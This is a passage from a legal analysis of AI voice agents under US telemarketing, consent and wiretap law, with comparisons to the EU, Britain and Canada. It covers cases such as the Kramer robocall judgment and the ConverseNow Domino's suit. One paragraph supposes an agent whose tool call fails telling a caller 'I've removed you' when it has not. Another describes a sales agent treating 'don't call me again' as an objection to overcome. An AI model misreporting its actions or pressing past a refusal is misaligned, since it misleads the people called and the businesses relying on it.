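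No court later decided whether Voice Broadcasting or Life was the caller. The voters dropped their claims against Lingo on the day of McAuliffe's order, in the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025). The next day McAuliffe denied them a preliminary injunction in another order of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. He found that they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without one and that their request was too vague.

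Voice Broadcasting and Life then settled under a *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) that took effect on 23 May and required no payment. The companies acknowledged that the calls "had the potential to intimidate voters" and agreed to check future campaigns. Each customer must sign a statement for every number it wants to display, and software must confirm before dialling that the statement exists and belongs to that customer. An employee must also listen to each recording. If a campaign turns out to use a false number or to intimidate people, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund and alert the authorities.

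Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended judgment against Kramer, the remaining defendant, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Kramer had not dialled the numbers, but he was liable for what Voice Broadcasting and Life did because they had acted as his agents. Each voter was entitled to $2,500, made up of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, and she tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not protect him, because the civil claims arose under different statutes and needed less proof. The Center Square (2025) reported that McAuliffe accepted the recommendation and banned Kramer from running similar campaigns anywhere in the United States.

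Although the League of Women Voters called this judgment a "critical precedent", it is a fairly weak one on who counts as a caller, because a defendant who never appears is taken to have admitted the facts alleged against him. The three awards total $22,500. The same award for each of the 9,581 calls would have come to about $72 million.

### Three agents under the test

Suppose the insurer uploads a list of mobile numbers and a sales script to a platform and starts the calls. The insurer has chosen the recipients, the time and the purpose, so it is the caller under the FCC's approach, much as TextMe's users were. It doesn't matter much that the platform's software improvises most of the sentences. The platform would come closer to being the caller if it also supplied the list, as Voice Broadcasting offered to do. It would also be at risk if it kept dialling after learning that the people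 on the list had never consented.

Now suppose the insurer asks only for fifty new customers a month, and the platform's agent picks the numbers from databases, decides when to ring and tries again the next week if nobody answers. This is much more like Glide, and the platform is probably the caller. The insurer may also be liable, because the platform is selling on its behalf. If the insurer built the agent itself on a general-purpose model, no platform makes these choices. The insurer set up a system to choose strangers and phone them, and it can't blame the model's supplier for the system's choices.

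The hardest of these cases is the consumer who tells an assistant to "find me a plumber". The assistant phones six plumbers, several of whom work alone and use a mobile for business, so the consent rule applies to the calls to those mobiles. The user didn't choose the plumbers or the time, and may have expected a web search, so the assistant's maker looks like the caller. The maker could argue that, unlike Glide, it wasn't advertising itself, and that its calls, like YouMail's texts, answered one person's request. But YouMail texted only people who had just phoned its user, which these plumbers had not done.

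A confirmation screen like Gemini's could change who counts as the caller. If the user sees a list of six plumbers and taps "call all", that resembles TextMe, whose users could invite their whole address book at once. The tap might shift liability from Google to the user, who could then owe $3,000 if none of the six plumbers had consented and all of them used mobiles.

That would be a bad result, because the screen is there to let users stop a mistaken call, and most of them don't know that a federal consent rule exists. A court could avoid that result by asking who was able to judge whether the calls were lawful. The FCC's instruction to consider "the goals and purposes" of the Act allows that question, although a judge who follows the statute's wording closely may not ask it.

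### Whether platforms should answer for their customers' calls

The argument for making platforms responsible is that they can prevent many bad calls at once, and cheaply. A platform can refuse to dial at night, limit how often it calls the same person and block all of a customer's calls to anyone who has asked not to be called. One software change can cover thousands of deployers, many of them small businesses that have never heard of the TCPA. Platforms are also easier to find and collect from than some of their customers, as Kramer's attitude to his fine suggests. The settlement with Voice Broadcasting and Life shows that calling companies can agree to a detailed set of checks, but not how well those checks work.

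The main argument against treating the platform as the caller is that it often can't know whether the called party consented. Consent may depend on a form filled in on an insurer's website, or on what a patient told a receptionist two years ago. The platform could demand copies, but it would then hold large amounts of other companies' customer data and would still struggle to spot a forged form. Damages are also out of proportion to what a platform earns. At the top of Retell AI's price range, $500 in damages for one unlawful call equals the revenue from about 800 two-minute calls.

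Some of the settlement's checks would also work badly for AI voice agents. An employee can listen to one recording that 9,581 people will hear, but an agent says something different in every call, so the employee could review only its instructions and a sample of conversations.

Making liability depend on what the platform knew may discourage platforms from looking at what their customers are doing, although it seems a fair compromise. Voice Broadcasting suggested an opt-out sentence, which the law requires, and that suggestion became the best evidence that it knew what was in the message. A better rule would require platforms to control what they can observe, such as the number displayed, the hours and frequency of calls, and the handling of requests to stop, and hold them liable if they failed. The deployer would remain responsible for consent unless the platform chose the people to call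 or had been told that consent was missing.

The consent judgment of May 2025 comes close to such a rule, but it binds only two companies and concerns election calls. The plaintiffs in the two 2026 lawsuits over AI calls described earlier sued the businesses that wanted the calls made. Plaintiffs have reason to start with the business that hoped to gain from a call, because it is usually the easiest to connect to the call. They have more reason to pursue the platform when the deployer has no money, or when the software chose whom to call.

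## Consent to be called, and withdrawing it

The party legally treated as the caller normally has to prove that the called party agreed to the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) does not define "prior express consent", so the FCC and the courts have had to decide what form consent takes, what it covers and how it ends. An insurer with an AI sales agent may now need a signed agreement in one state and only a spoken "yes" in another.

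### Four grades of consent

- No consent: the called party has never given the caller a number or permission to use it.
- Consent implied by giving a number: a patient writes her mobile number on the clinic's registration form, and nobody mentions calls.
- Express consent: the patient says or writes that the clinic may phone her with reminders.
- Express consent in writing: the customer signs an agreement that authorises a seller to make marketing calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice to a stated number. It must also make clear that nobody has to sign in order to buy something. An electronic signature is enough.

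The FCC accepts what amounts to implied consent, although the Act requires "express" consent. In 1992 it reasoned that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. It later limited the invitation to calls related to the reason for giving the number, so a clinic can phone about an appointment but not about a friend's insurance business. *McLaughlin* has since freed judges to read the Act for themselves. If one rejected the FCC's reading, clinics that hold thousands of numbers and no other permission would lack valid consent to call them.

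| | Mobile | Home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder call | Express consent, which the patient usually gives by supplying the number | None, within FCC limits on the number of calls |
| Sales call | Express consent in writing under FCC rules, though some courts accept spoken consent | The same |

The FCC also exempts some health care calls to mobiles, but only if the patient pays nothing for the call and the clinic meets several other conditions, so it is safer for a clinic to get consent.

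Banks have a similar exemption for fraud alerts. They may call or text a customer without consent up to three times per incident over three days. Until recently, they could use only a number the customer had given them. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order published in September, proposed letting them use numbers from other reliable sources, such as an authorised family member or the caller ID from an earlier call. Gayed (2026) reported in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* that this change took effect on 25 November.

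Consent must come before the call, so the insurer's agent cannot start a sales call by asking for it. When a customer phones in an order, though, the pizzeria's agent can ask before the call ends whether the pizzeria may ring her with offers. The FCC said in 2012 that a voice recording can serve as the signature on a written consent, so even the strictest grade of consent can be given by telephone. The agent would still have to read out all the required terms, which is a lot for a customer to listen to after placing an order.

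### The rule that limited consent to one seller

A woman who wants quotes for car insurance enters her number on a comparison website and ticks a box that allows calls from its "marketing partners", which may number in the hundreds. The site sells her details, and every buyer treats the tick as written consent. In 2023 the FCC tried to stop this by limiting each consent to one identified seller and requiring the calls to relate logically and topically to the website where she gave consent.

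The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck down both requirements in January 2025, days before they were due to take effect. It held that they went beyond the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent". A person can knowingly agree to hear from forty insurers at once, and the Act does not require separate consent for each.

That is a sound reading of the words, but it doesn't make every such list valid. If the woman didn't know the list existed, it is hard to see how she expressly consented to calls from the companies on it. Without the FCC's rule, someone has to argue that point separately for each website. AI voice agents make the problem more pressing. Forty insurers with human salespeople would call her over several days, if they called at all, whereas forty AI agents could call within a minute of her ticking the box. At the GPT-Live and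 Twilio rates, forty two-minute calls would cost about $5 in total, before charges for the text model.

### *Bradford* and *Bradley*: whether a spoken yes is enough

Sovereign Pest Control treated Radley Bradford's home under a service plan and phoned him with recorded messages inviting him to book "renewal inspections". He brought a class action in Texas, arguing that the calls were telemarketing and that he had never consented in writing. The district court found that the messages were informational, so the consent he gave by entering into the contract was enough.

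On 26 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the result for a much broader reason. According to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*, the court held that the Act requires the same "prior express consent" for telemarketing and non-telemarketing calls, and that people can give it orally or in writing. The FCC had admitted in 2012 that the Act did not specify the form of consent, and had required written consent partly to match a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on recorded sales calls.

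The district court in *Bradford* had found his consent in the contract, whereas *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com*, decided in Maryland on 20 March, was about spoken consent. Deborah Bradley joined a dental savings plan in 2018 and allegedly agreed orally to receive recorded calls. When the plan expired, the company kept sending her recorded messages urging her to renew. According to Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright*, the judge had already let her sue on behalf of other former customers, but reconsidered after *McLaughlin*, held that her spoken consent satisfied the Act, and decertified the class.

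On the bare text, the courts are probably right, because "express" describes how clear consent is, and spoken consent can be perfectly clear. Still, the FCC's argument is stronger than these results suggest. Congress authorised it to "prescribe regulations to implement" the Act, and a writing requirement can be seen as a rule about proof, which an agency that receives so many complaints is well placed to make. The Maryland judge answered that a power to implement the Act is not a power to interpret it.

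The level of consent the insurer needs therefore depends on the court. Federal judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi must follow *Bradford*. The Maryland decision binds no other judge. The Eleventh Circuit criticised the written-consent rule in 2025 but left it standing, and Womble Bond Dickinson expect the question to return there. In most of the country, a judge could still rule either way. A customer in Houston may also be able to sue a Californian insurer in California, where *Bradford* is not binding. An insurer that phones people nationwide would be unwise to stop using signed consent forms.

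*Bradley* may matter most for its effect on class actions. If the law requires a signature, a court can check consent for 10,000 customers by looking at whether the company has their signatures. If spoken consent is enough, someone may have to establish what each customer said, and a judge could decide that the claims are too different to try together. Few people will sue alone for $500, so the $5 million liability described earlier could shrink to a handful of small claims, even if the damages for each claim stayed the same.

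Spoken consent is also harder to trust when software collects it. The pizzeria's agent could ask about offers and mistake an "ok" that only means "I'm listening" for a yes, as two agents did in the freight negotiations described earlier. The log could show a clear question and a clear yes even if the customer had heard only the first few words of the question, and the later calls would confuse her. If the pizzeria relies on spoken consent, it should at least keep the audio of the exchange, subject to the rules on recording.

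The FTC's rule may not fill the gap, because it requires written consent for prerecorded sales calls, and an agent that composes its sentences during the call arguably isn't making a prerecorded call.

State law can be stricter than the TCPA, which expressly preserves tougher state rules on calls within the state, but an insurer calling from outside the state might argue that its calls are a federal matter. *Bradford* interprets the federal Act, so it is no defence to a claim under Pennsylvania's new telemarketing law, SB 992, which also covers artificial voices. One unlawful sales call to a 70-year-old in Pittsburgh could in principle cost the insurer $4,500, combining the state maximum of $3,000 for people over 60 with $1,500 under federal law.

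### Asking the caller to stop

The Act does not mention withdrawing consent. In 2015 the FCC ruled that people may do so in "any reasonable manner" that clearly expresses their wish, and that a caller cannot insist on its own method. Telling an agent during the call plainly qualifies. Rules from 2024 added examples that always count as reasonable, such as pressing a key, using an opt-out website, or texting a standard word like "stop", "quit" or "unsubscribe". The rules also gave callers at most ten business days to comply, as Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) describes.

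Callers must act on a withdrawal of consent within a reasonable time, and no later than ten business days. An agent that phones every working day could call ten more times before that deadline. If the agent can update the calling list before the customer hangs up, it is hard to argue that ten business days is reasonable. The FCC is now asking whether to shorten the limit. Two industry groups and the National Consumer Law Center have jointly suggested seven business days, with an exception for callers that can justify taking longer.

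The 2024 rules also contained a "revoke all" provision. A patient who asked the clinic to stop one kind of automated call would have withdrawn consent to every kind, even on unrelated subjects. Banks pointed out that a customer who stopped payment reminders would also lose fraud alerts and login codes. In a survey that the American Bankers Association submitted, 62% of respondents said they were concerned about this. A bank lobby's survey is not strong evidence, but consumer groups agreed with the basic complaint, and no commenter opposed changing the rule.

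The FCC postponed the provision to April 2026, then to January 2027, and then replaced it before it applied. Under the version in force since 25 November 2026, callers may treat a request to stop an informational call as covering only that category of call. The FCC's draft kept a broader rule for telemarketing, under which one request ends consent to all automated marketing calls from that caller.

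The National Consumer Law Center had supported the change on the condition that callers tell people a request to stop calls covers only one kind of call, and offer an automated way to stop them all. The draft imposed neither requirement and only asked for comment on the second. Somebody who wants no automated calls from a hospital may therefore have to refuse reminders, bills and surveys one at a time. The draft describes this burden as minimal, which is probably true if the hospital makes three kinds of call but less so if it makes a dozen.

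The other change, which matters more for AI voice agents, lets callers designate how consent must be withdrawn and ignore requests made any other way. The draft allows three methods, separately or together: an automated voice or key-press mechanism on the call, standard words in reply to a text, and a website or telephone number for opt-outs. The caller must disclose the chosen method clearly on the call or in the text. A caller that designates no method must still honour any reasonable request.

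Companies had argued that reading unusual requests by hand was slow and expensive. One industry commenter accused some litigants of avoiding the simple opt-out and writing ambiguous phrases that software would miss, so that they could sue over the next message. That was a fair complaint about programs that match keywords, but a language model can recognise most ways of saying "leave me alone". The FCC relaxed the duty as language models were making it cheaper to fulfil.

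### When the patient says "please don't ring again"

Suppose the clinic has designated a website for withdrawing consent, and its agent mentions the address at the start of the reminder call. The patient says, "Please don't ring again." The agent recognises the request and may even apologise. Under the draft's wording, the clinic can still phone her the next month because she did not use the website. This is a poor result, because she clearly told the only party on the line, and a person who hears an apology will reasonably think the calls will stop.

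If the clinic designates an automated voice mechanism instead, the agent itself is probably that mechanism, and the clinic then has to accept opt-outs that patients speak to it. No list of standard opt-out words exists for speech, and a clinic that chose a conversational agent has little basis for objecting when patients opt out in their own words. The insurer has less choice in the sales call. The FCC's rules already require artificial-voice telemarketing calls to include an automated opt-out by voice or key press, so the insurer can't send the customer to a website instead.

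Some requests are harder to interpret than the patient's. "I'm driving" is a reason to call later, or perhaps not at all. "Not interested" turns down the insurance but doesn't clearly refer to future calls, though most people who say it would be annoyed to get the same call next week. "Don't call me at work" limits when the agent may call or which number it may use. Even "stop", the standard opt-out word in text messages, may only mean that the agent should stop talking for a moment.

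If the clinic's agent wrongly takes "stop" as a withdrawal, a patient may miss a reminder and then an appointment. If the insurer's agent misses a real withdrawal, each later call may cost the insurer $500 or more. A sales agent should therefore treat doubtful cases as withdrawals. A clinic's agent should instead ask one short question, such as whether the patient wants to stop the reminders or all automated calls. The answer would also establish which category of calls the patient means, which the new rule otherwise lets the clinic assume.

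When a patient withdraws consent, the agent can reasonably ask one question but should not try to change the patient's mind. Many sales scripts include instructions for overcoming objections, and an agent that follows them too faithfully may treat "don't call me again" as one more objection. The deployer can test for this before the campaign starts by giving the agent a few hundred differently worded refusals and counting how many it accepts.

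After recognising a request to stop calling, the agent also has to update the dialling list, usually through a tool call, and every other system that phones the same person has to check that list. If the tool call fails, the agent may say "I've removed you" when it hasn't. The recording would then be strong evidence for the customer, and might help to show that the next call was a knowing violation, for which a court can triple the damages.

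A person who says "You've got the wrong number" has no consent to withdraw. The clinic's patient may have given up the number, and the telephone company may have assigned it to somebody else. Consent belongs to the person who gave it, so it does not transfer with the number. Callers can check a national database of reassigned numbers before they dial, but an agent that is told it has the wrong number should stop calling even if the database does not list the number as reassigned.

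### The petition on political calls

Political campaigns may make up to three automated calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent, but generally need consent for such calls to mobiles, according to the FCC's consumer guide *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*. On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, filed a petition that would remove that difference for noncommercial political calls, including those in an AI voice.

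The request covered all callers, not just the group. It proposed the conditions that apply to landlines: no more than three calls per caller to each line in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list for each organisation. The person called could not be charged. The group called its filing a waiver request, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) noted that the group also sought an exemption from the Act itself. The bureau set a reply deadline of 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections.

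According to The Dispute Index, the group argued that the current rules "chill important political speech" and pointed out that the FCC already exempts calls to mobiles about package deliveries. In *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the group also said AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. The point about languages is a good one, because a campaign with no Vietnamese-speaking volunteers could use an agent to answer a voter's questions in Vietnamese.

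Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that a waiver would weaken a major deterrent, even though other laws against deceiving voters would remain. He also worried that voters would not know how an agent was capturing and reusing what they told it. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice raised a problem specific to conversational agents, which could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate a voter with incomplete information. EPIC argued that unwanted political calls to mobiles are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

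The proposed limit is weaker than it looks because it applies to each caller separately. If twenty campaigns and outside groups called voters in a close district, each voter could get sixty calls in the final month. A million one-minute conversations would cost about $64,000 at the GPT-Live and Twilio rates, plus the cost of the text model, which is little for a well-funded group. Panditharatne's concern also deserves more weight than the comparison with landlines gives it, because journalists and opponents can obtain and check a recorded message, but an agent tells each voter something different.

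The free-speech argument is also a problem for the group. In 2020, in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, the Supreme Court struck down an exception to the same restriction for calls about government debts, because the exception favoured one kind of speech over others. It left in place the ban on other automated calls to mobiles, including political ones. An exemption only for political calls would also favour one kind of speech, so a charity or a business could challenge it on that ground.

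The FCC said in October that it had no plans to issue an order, and it does not appear to have ruled on the petition before the elections on 3 November or in the month after them. Campaigns still need consent to call mobile phones with an AI voice.

### Automated calls in Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU, Britain and Canada also require consent for automated marketing calls, but they describe the machine differently. That difference matters for the insurer's sales call. The clinic's reminder is not marketing, so it falls outside these consent rules in all three places as long as the agent doesn't try to sell the patient anything.

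Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for direct marketing by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". A conversing agent easily fits this description because it dials and speaks without a person, and the Directive does not require the speech to be prerecorded. The insurer could argue that its staff intervened by writing the instructions, but somebody also had to set up every older calling machine. The argument is stronger if an employee follows each conversation and can take over than if one employee supervises fifty at once.

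Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003 implemented that Directive with narrower wording. Regulation 19 requires consent for marketing communications "comprising recorded matter" that an automated calling system transmits. It defines such a system as one that can dial a series of numbers automatically and transmit sounds that "are not live speech". A synthetic voice is probably not live speech, even when software generates it in real time. But sentences the agent composes during the call are not recorded matter in any ordinary sense.

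Read literally, the British regulation may treat an AI sales agent's calls as ordinary marketing calls rather than automated ones. With some exceptions, such as pensions, a company can make ordinary marketing calls to people who have neither objected nor joined the national opt-out register. This is nearly the reverse of the American position, where "artificial" covers the agent even if "prerecorded" does not. A British court could still apply the rule on automated calls by reading the regulation in line with the Directive behind it. A deployer that plays the same audio clip at the start of every call may also need consent, because a stored opening line would count as recorded matter.

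Canada's telecommunications regulator has the clearest wording. Its rules require telemarketers to get express consent before using automatic equipment that stores or produces telephone numbers and conveys a "pre-recorded or synthesized voice message". The insurer could object that a conversation is not a "message", as a defendant might under the American Act's clause on calls to homes, but the objection is no stronger in Canada.

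European and British data protection law also makes consent easier to withdraw than the FCC now does, because it requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. A customer who agreed over the telephone to receive marketing calls should therefore be able to end them the same way, and an insurer that sent her to a website instead would struggle to show that this was as easy.

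## Recording, transcribing and listening in

Wiretap laws, many of them older than the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), govern recording separately, so permission to phone somebody does not include permission to record what they say. These laws also apply to the order call, which the TCPA doesn't cover. In California, a customer can claim $5,000 for each violation, ten times the basic award under the TCPA.

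A human order-taker can write down an address and forget the rest of the call. An AI voice agent can't reply to anything until a computer has received the customer's speech, and that computer usually belongs to the platform or the model company, not to the pizzeria. Four things can then happen to the speech:

- Live processing: the software works out what the customer wants and prepares a reply. No conversation is possible without this.
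- Transcription: the software turns the speech into text. A cascade has to do this in order to reply, but a single speech model could in principle work without a transcript.
- Storage: a company keeps the audio, the text or both after the call. The pizzeria needs the order, but it can make the pizza without a recording.
- Reuse: a company uses stored calls for something else, such as training its models.

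A platform that deletes everything when the customer hangs up may still need consent, because some wiretap laws forbid outsiders to learn what people are saying during a call, even if they keep no recording.

### One-party and all-party consent

The federal Wiretap Act follows a one-party rule, under which only one participant in a conversation has to consent to the recording, and that participant can be the one who makes it. California and roughly ten other states follow an all-party rule, which requires everyone's consent, for at least some calls.

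The federal one-party consent rule does not protect anyone who intercepts a call in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a lawsuit against the meeting notetaker Granola that relies on this exception. The plaintiff argues that Granola's alleged breaches of California privacy law are the separate wrongs, so one participant's consent is not enough. If courts accepted this argument broadly, the federal rule would have little effect in states that require every party's consent, because recording without that consent would itself count as the unlawful purpose. There is good reason to doubt the argument, since the wrong must be independent of the interception.

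Federal law also exempts communication providers that intercept calls in the ordinary course of business. Megan Lisota, a dental patient, sued Heartland Dental, alleging that a RingCentral AI product monitored her calls to a practice that Heartland supports. She said Heartland used the results to triage callers and find missed chances to book appointments, according to the National Law Review. The court dismissed her case in January 2026, treating the automated analysis as part of the telephone service that RingCentral sells, as Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) explains. Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that the judge dismissed the case again on 24 July. A platform that sells only a talking agent could use the same defence, although it is harder to describe training a model for other clients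 as part of one client's telephone service.

Suppose a clinic in Arizona, where only one party to a call has to consent to recording, records a call to a patient in California. Federal law sets a minimum and lets states demand more. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, as Georgia law allowed. The California Supreme Court applied California's stricter rule, but refused damages for past calls because the company could reasonably have relied on Georgia law. Companies can't easily use that defense now, so the Arizona clinic needs the patient's consent. Because a mobile number doesn't show where the patient is, the simplest solution is to announce the recording on every call.

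### The Domino's call

Eliza Taylor of Oakland phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She gave her name, address and credit card details, believing that only Domino's was on the line. The voice came from ConverseNow, a platform that answers calls for more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states, according to the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

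Taylor filed a class action against ConverseNow under the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) on 30 January 2025. Daniel Padilla had dropped a similar suit against both ConverseNow and Domino's the day before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino's Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025). Much of Taylor's evidence came from ConverseNow itself. On its website, the company promoted a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month. Human staff might listen in to finish a complex order and help the system learn from it. In its privacy policy, the company said it used the information to improve its advertisements, products and services.

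On 11 August 2025, Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss the case. Her order shows that a claim like this can go forward. She did not decide whether ConverseNow broke the law, because at that stage she had to assume that Taylor's factual allegations were true.

The four clauses of Section 631, CIPA's wiretapping provision, forbid tapping a telephone line, learning the contents of a message "in transit" without the consent of all parties, using information obtained in either way, and helping someone else do any of these things. But California courts exempt the parties to a conversation from liability for listening to it, so ConverseNow tried to show that it was not a third party.

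### Tape recorder or second listener

Both sides relied on cases that are decades old. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his telephone conversation and later played the tape to others. The court held that he had not broken section 631, since only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked somebody to listen in secretly while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the listener. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live.

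Federal judges have drawn two tests from these cases. Under the extension test, a software company that only serves its client is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the usual example. Noom used software from FullStory to replay the clicks and keystrokes of visitors to its website. The plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data for itself, so the court treated the company as an extension of Noom.

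Under the capability test, the software company is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does so. *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) adopted this test for similar software. The judge reasoned that the second clause of section 631 concerns learning what somebody said and the third concerns using it, so requiring use under the second clause would make the third redundant. The court in *Ribas* also did not consider what the secret listener meant to do with the information.

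*Ambriz v. Google*, decided in February 2025, extended the capability test to AI on customer service calls. Google's Cloud Contact Center AI can answer callers itself or transcribe a call and suggest replies to a human employee. The court found it plausible that Google could use data from the calls because Google's terms allowed this with the business client's permission, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google also argued that the software had listened to the calls and was not a "person" under the statute. The court replied that Google was a legal person acting through its technology. This is plainly right, because otherwise a company could escape most laws by automating the conduct they forbid.

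An earlier ruling in the same case had favored Google for a narrower reason. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they run their own services. The first complaint concerned calls to Verizon, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that Google had acted as Verizon's agent. A pizzeria's platform can't use this exemption, because the pizzeria is not a telephone company.

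Illston adopted the capability test, but Taylor's claim would probably have survived the extension test too, because it alleged that ConverseNow actually used calls to improve its product. That allegation was missing in *Graham*. The choice between the tests matters more for a platform that stores calls and does nothing else with them.

Defenders of the extension test can point out that businesses now rent most of their software. Any company whose servers handle a call could technically misuse it, so a literal capability test would treat nearly every supplier as a wiretapper. The argument about the third clause is also weaker than it seems, because that clause could still apply to people who use what someone else intercepted.

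In practice, judges have applied the capability test less literally. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a case about online chat, the court dismissed the first complaint because it didn't show that Salesforce could use the messages for anything except serving its client. The court let the second complaint proceed because it described how Salesforce trained its AI on the messages. Courts look at terms of service and privacy policies, so a platform can reduce its risk by promising not to reuse calls and building its system to keep that promise.

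The capability test has a large practical advantage early in a lawsuit, because a customer can read a privacy policy but may need the lawsuit to find out what happens on a company's servers. Requiring her to prove actual use at that stage would reward platforms for disclosing as little as possible. By trial, when both sides have seen the evidence, actual reuse is a better dividing line because it distinguishes ConverseNow from a tape recorder.

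Neither cassette-era case fits a voice agent well, because both involved two people talking while somebody or something else listened. Taylor could order without anybody from Domino's on the line, and ConverseNow argued that it was itself a party to the call because callers never reached Domino's. Illston replied that callers dialled Domino's and thought they were talking to Domino's, while ConverseNow had redirected the call. That reply is not entirely convincing, since a person who lies about his employer is still the person on the other end of the line. A better answer might be that ConverseNow acted for Domino's when it took the order, and for itself when it kept the conversation to train its software. The claim is easiest to accept for any human staff who listened in, because they would have been second listeners much like the one in *Ribas*.

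### Whether a pizza order is confidential

Taylor also sued under section 632, which forbids recording or eavesdropping on a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. Being a party to the communication is no defence under this section, so a pizzeria that records its own calls needs the customer's consent if the calls are confidential.

Legally, a conversation is confidential if one of the parties reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject is dull. ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Judge Illston called this argument flippant. Taylor had given her name, address and card details, which was enough for her claim to continue.

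This definition may protect people less as AI agents spread, because a customer who assumes that every AI agent records its calls no longer expects an unrecorded call. A pizzeria whose agent says it is an AI but doesn't mention recording could argue that the customer should have guessed the call was being recorded. Courts should resist that argument, because software can process speech without storing it and the pizzeria could have mentioned the recording in the same sentence.

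### Later rulings, and the problem of standing

ConverseNow agreed in June 2026 to settle Taylor's case, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on proven facts. *Ambriz* was still undecided that month. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that Google moved to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that its clients had told callers about the recording and the use of third-party service providers. If callers did consent to what Google was doing, the choice of test would no longer matter.

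No appeals court appears to have chosen between the two tests, but the Ninth Circuit has shown that plaintiffs must eventually support their claims with evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a case about the shoe company's website chat, the evidence showed at most that a supplier could read customers' messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A voice agent platform would find it harder to win on that point, because its software has to interpret the words as they arrive.

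Defendants can now also argue that a plaintiff lacks standing, meaning that the plaintiff has not suffered the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a claim. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, decided 15 days after the ConverseNow order, software had tracked a woman's behaviour on a website. The Ninth Circuit held that she lacked standing because she identified nothing embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private in the data.

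Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that this could make the capability test unenforceable in federal court, since the ability to misuse data is not an injury. That probably goes too far, because the test decides who counts as an outsider, and the customer can prove her injury separately. She can do so by showing what the outsider captured, such as a card number and a home address, which are much more private than mouse movements.

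Other customers may find it harder to show an injury that gives them standing to sue. In a case against the call software company Talkdesk, a judge found that telephone numbers and questions about store hours, events and products were "simply not private or personal enough", according to Bloomberg Law's *Talkdesk Suit Over Recorded Help Calls Lacks Standing to Proceed* (2025). Someone who orders a pizza for collection and pays in cash may lack standing for the same reason.

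Differences between customers can also defeat a class action. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to certify a class in a CIPA case against the advertising company Magnite, because the court would have to examine each member's injury. In a case about restaurant calls, though, the platform's transcripts might make it fairly easy to separate customers who read out a card number from those who only asked about closing time.

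A plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant sued the maker of the agent that answered. She filed in a California court and made only state-law claims. Bleicher and Landis suggest she probably did this to keep the case there.

Thompson also relies on section 632.7, which covers recordings of certain mobile and cordless calls whether or not they are confidential. That claim looks weaker since *Guerra v. Papa John's*, decided on 23 June 2026. The call centre had used internet-connected computers, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that section 632.7 applies only if both ends of the call use the kinds of telephone it lists, as Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) explains. Most voice agents also use internet telephony,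 so this reading would exclude their calls. But other judges don't have to follow it, and the court in *Ambriz* had refused to limit section 631 to landlines.

### What SB 690 changed

In October 2025 a federal judge called CIPA "a total mess" and urged the state legislature to "step up", according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025). The legislature was already considering SB 690, introduced in March 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much narrower version on 30 September 2026, but it does almost nothing to help companies that use voice agents.

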